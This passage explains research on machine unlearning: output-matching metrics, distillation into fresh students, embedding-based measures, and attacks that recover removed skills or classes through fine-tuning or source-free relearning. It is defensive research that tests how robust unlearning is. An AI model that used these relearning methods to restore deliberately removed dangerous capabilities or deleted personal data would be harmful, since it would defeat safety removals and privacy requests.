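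KLoM has weaknesses too. A margin does not show which wrong classes receive the remaining probability, so a student that classifies rockets as furniture could score the same as one that classifies them as trees. The histograms may also be coarse. The researchers limit margins to between −100 and 100 and sort them into 20 bins. If the bins divide that range evenly, each is 10 units wide, and one bin covers margins from even odds to near certainty. The measure would be much finer if the bins covered only the margins that occur for each example.

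### Estimating what a retrained model would output

To make the method practical, Georgiev and colleagues replace the retrained model's outputs with estimates. They train many models on random halves of the data and use regression to work out how much each training example i raises or lowers the score for image x. This effect is βᵢ(x). The estimated score after retraining is

estimate(x) = original score(x) − Σ βᵢ(x),

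where the sum runs over the forget set. For example, suppose that the original model gives a forgotten car photograph a score of 6 for "car". Training on the photograph itself contributed 4 of that, and a similar photograph in the forget set contributed 0.8. The estimate after removing both is 1.2. Counting only the photograph's effect on itself would give 2, and Georgiev and colleagues found that this shortcut worked for random forget sets but not for groups of similar images.

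Students trained on the estimates did nearly as well as students trained on a retrained model's real outputs. They also beat all the earlier gradient-based methods in the comparison, many of which did worse overall than the unchanged original model. The largest remaining deviations were on a minority of retained images, where fine-tuning seemed to undo some of the original overfitting.

The main results required 20,000 extra models, although 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. The reported compute excludes these models because one set of estimates can serve many deletion requests. Another estimator, TRAK, used about a thousandth of the compute and gave worse results, though they were still better than those of earlier methods. According to Georgiev and colleagues, even the most efficient estimators need at least roughly as much computation as training the original model. A partially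 trained teacher needs far less compute for a single request, but it has to estimate the retrained model's predictions from one short training run.

### The same outputs from different weights

A developer could also skip the fine-tuning and subtract the estimated effects from the original model's scores for each prediction. Georgiev and colleagues also tested this, and the corrected outputs were close to those of retrained models for almost all images. But the weights had not changed, so they still contained everything the original model learned from the forget set. The researchers point out that this method would not be enough if privacy required deleting the original model or if the developer wanted to share the weights.

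In the ridge regression example, matching the outputs does determine the weights. If X is the matrix of all training examples and η is the learning rate, the student's weights after t steps satisfy

θ_t − θ_retrained = (I − 2η XᵀX)ᵗ (θ_original − θ_retrained).

The original and retrained weights are both combinations of the training examples' features, so the difference between them shrinks to zero with a suitable learning rate. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, because very different weights can produce nearly the same outputs.

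Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what this means for language models. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. Korean was the skill to forget, so the English-only model served as the retrained model. They then trained two student models to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. In a parallel experiment with models of about 300 million parameters, the skill to forget was multiplication and division, and the skill to keep was addition and subtraction.

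Both students matched their teacher almost exactly, with a KL divergence near zero. The researchers then trained all three models on the forgotten skill for up to 500 steps, which for Korean meant about 8 million tokens (short pieces of text). They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point, to imitate a determined attacker. The student that had started from the bilingual model regained the skill quickly, while the student with a random start relearned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean.

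The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The student in the two-teacher method also starts as a copy of the original model. So even with a perfect teacher, its weights could still contain what the original model learned from the forget set.

### Distilling into a fresh student

Lee and colleagues turned this finding into a method. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then distil the result into a student with random weights. One of the three unlearning methods they tried, MaxEnt, pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability on the forgotten material, much as a random teacher does. It raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the 12.5 that equal probabilities over the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give. The loss on English rose only from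 4.94 to 4.99. But a short period of further training brought much of the Korean back.

The fresh students were more resistant to relearning with all three methods, and some came close to a model that had never trained on the forgotten skill. But the initial unlearning still had to work well. In one arithmetic test it worked poorly, and the fresh student relearned quickly, presumably because the teacher's outputs still reflected some of the skill.

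Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distillation. They replaced each weight with

(1 − α) · old weight + α · β · random weight,

where α sets how much of the old weight is lost and β the size of the noise. With α at 0.6, recovering the retained skills took about 35% of the original training data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At the strongest settings, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute.

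This saves much less than the two-teacher method does, even with a partially trained teacher. For a small image classifier with a known list of deleted images, retraining would take little more computation and would remove their influence exactly. Distillation is easier to justify for large language models, where finding every relevant document is difficult. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

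It is also harder to apply at scale. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, setting α to 0.25 lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 55% to 49%. Setting it to 0.6 lowered accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to distilling on far too little text, 0.015% as much as the model's original training data.

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a personal account by one of the team, argues that robust unlearning that takes little compute may be an incoherent goal. On this view, a network has no separate part for each skill, so removing a skill means rebuilding the structure that supports it. The account accepts that suppressing the behaviour may be enough for some threats, and describes damage to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for robust removal.

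### Internal representations of forgotten records

*RULER* compares models one step before their outputs, using the embeddings from the second-to-last layer. Two of its measures matter most here. The first, M₂, compares the student with a retrained model:

M₂ = mean similarity for forgotten records − median similarity for retained records,

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same record. A value of zero means that the models agree as well on forgotten records as on typical retained ones, and a negative value means that they agree less well on the forgotten records.

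The second measure, M₄, needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record, it takes the similarity to the nearest retained record and ranks it among the similarities between retained records and their own nearest neighbours. If a forgotten record is about as similar to its nearest retained record as retained records typically are to theirs, it should rank near the middle, at 0.50.

Cosma and Finke tested five methods with small networks on ten datasets of tabular records, using ten training seeds for each. One of the methods was the single-teacher version of Bad Teacher, which replaces the competent teacher with the true labels. This version also pulls the student towards the random teacher on the retain set, which the original two-teacher method never does.

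| Share of data forgotten | M₂, Bad Teacher version | M₂, range of the four other methods | M₄, Bad Teacher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0031 | −0.0047 to −0.0008 | 0.528 |
| 5% | −0.0037 | −0.0020 to −0.0010 | 0.514 |
| 10% | −0.0048 | −0.0021 to −0.0017 | 0.505 |

The Bad Teacher version passed the output tests at all three sizes. These tests require a membership attack's accuracy to stay close to 50% and the model to keep its accuracy. Yet M₂ was negative on all ten datasets at every size, and it stayed negative with three different random teachers. M₄ did not differ significantly from 0.50.

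The gaps in M₂ are consistent but tiny (less than 0.005 on a scale where 1 means identical directions). Cosma and Finke report no exploitable risk from them when an attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. The measure is also fragile. When they trained in small batches, as developers normally do, M₂ changed sign for three of the four other methods. When they used the mean instead of the median for retained records, only three of the twelve results for those methods remained significant, and five changed sign.

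Cosma and Finke interpret a negative M₂ as leftover memorisation, but damage from unlearning could also produce it. The four other methods left the forgotten records' embeddings further from the retrained model's, on average, than they had been before unlearning. A random teacher could plausibly have the same effect, since it pushes the model's outputs on forgotten records towards ones that a retrained model would not give.

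The limits of comparing outputs are clearer in a test on photographs of faces, where the network learned to predict gender, so its outputs did not directly indicate identity. Before unlearning, M₄ for all the images of selected people was between 0.73 and 0.94, and none of the methods tested brought it back to 0.50. However, 0.50 is not always the right target. On the tabular data, retrained models often deviated from 0.50 about as much as unlearned ones did, because some groups of records are unusual whether or not a model has trained on them.

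### Recovering a removed class

Low accuracy on a removed class also does not always mean that the model has forgotten it. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested whether someone with an unlearned model's weights, but none of its training data, can make it recognise the class again. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with three kinds of network. For several leading methods, they restored much of the model's ability to recognise the class with little loss of accuracy on the others, but some methods resisted recovery.

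A class can be partly recoverable even from a model that never trained on it because, for example, features learned from trucks also help to distinguish cars. Dehghani and colleagues therefore measure how much more recoverable the class is from each unlearned model than from a retrained one. It was more recoverable with only some of the methods, and those cases are the better evidence that information about the class remained. The researchers do not claim that anyone could reconstruct the original training images, even in those cases.

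The results vary too much between methods to predict how a partially trained teacher would do. A student that never predicts the removed class, like the ResNet18 in Chundawat and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, could still have features that separate that class from the others.

### When output similarity is the right target

Many people who use a model see only its predictions, not its weights. If the only aim is that nobody can learn anything about a deleted record from those predictions, then similarity to a retrained model's outputs is the right kind of target, and whatever else remains in the weights does not matter.

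The distance between output distributions also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose that an attacker sees one margin and must guess whether it came from an unlearned or a retrained model, with each equally likely. By Pinsker's inequality, the attacker is right with a probability of at most

½ + √(KLoM/8).

A KLoM of 0.02 limits an attacker's accuracy to 55%, and a KLoM of 0.5 limits it to 75%. At 2 or above, the formula sets no limit. An attacker who sees all the class probabilities, or queries the model on several related images, may exceed these limits.

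The guarantee holds only for the examples that researchers measure, so an average over the forget set is not enough. If someone asks a company to delete a photograph, the model's outputs for that photograph need to fall within the normal range for retrained models. Neither a ZRF score nor a single JS value can show that they do.

The aim of unlearning changes once other people can download the weights, fine-tune the model or obtain its embeddings, because outputs show only how the model currently behaves. This matters, for example, when removing a dangerous skill from a published model, which anyone can train further.

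The relearning tests are less directly relevant to a single deleted record. One photograph leaves a much smaller trace in a model than Korean, which made up half of the bilingual model's training data. An attacker also can't retrain a model on a person's photograph without already having the photograph. But an attacker may not need the deleted data. Dehghani and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and others in which fine-tuning an image classifier on retained data alone reversed the unlearning of individual examples.

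No one seems to have run any of these tests on a student of a partially trained teacher. The only uninformed teacher in *RULER* was a random network, while Georgiev and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used fully retrained models as teachers in their oracle-matching tests. A suitable experiment would train three identical copies of the original model, one with a random teacher, one with a partially trained teacher and one with a retrained teacher, then fine-tune all three students and a separately retrained model on the forgotten images. If the student of the retrained teacher relearned the images faster than the separately retrained model, better targets alone would not be enough to remove traces of the images from the weights.
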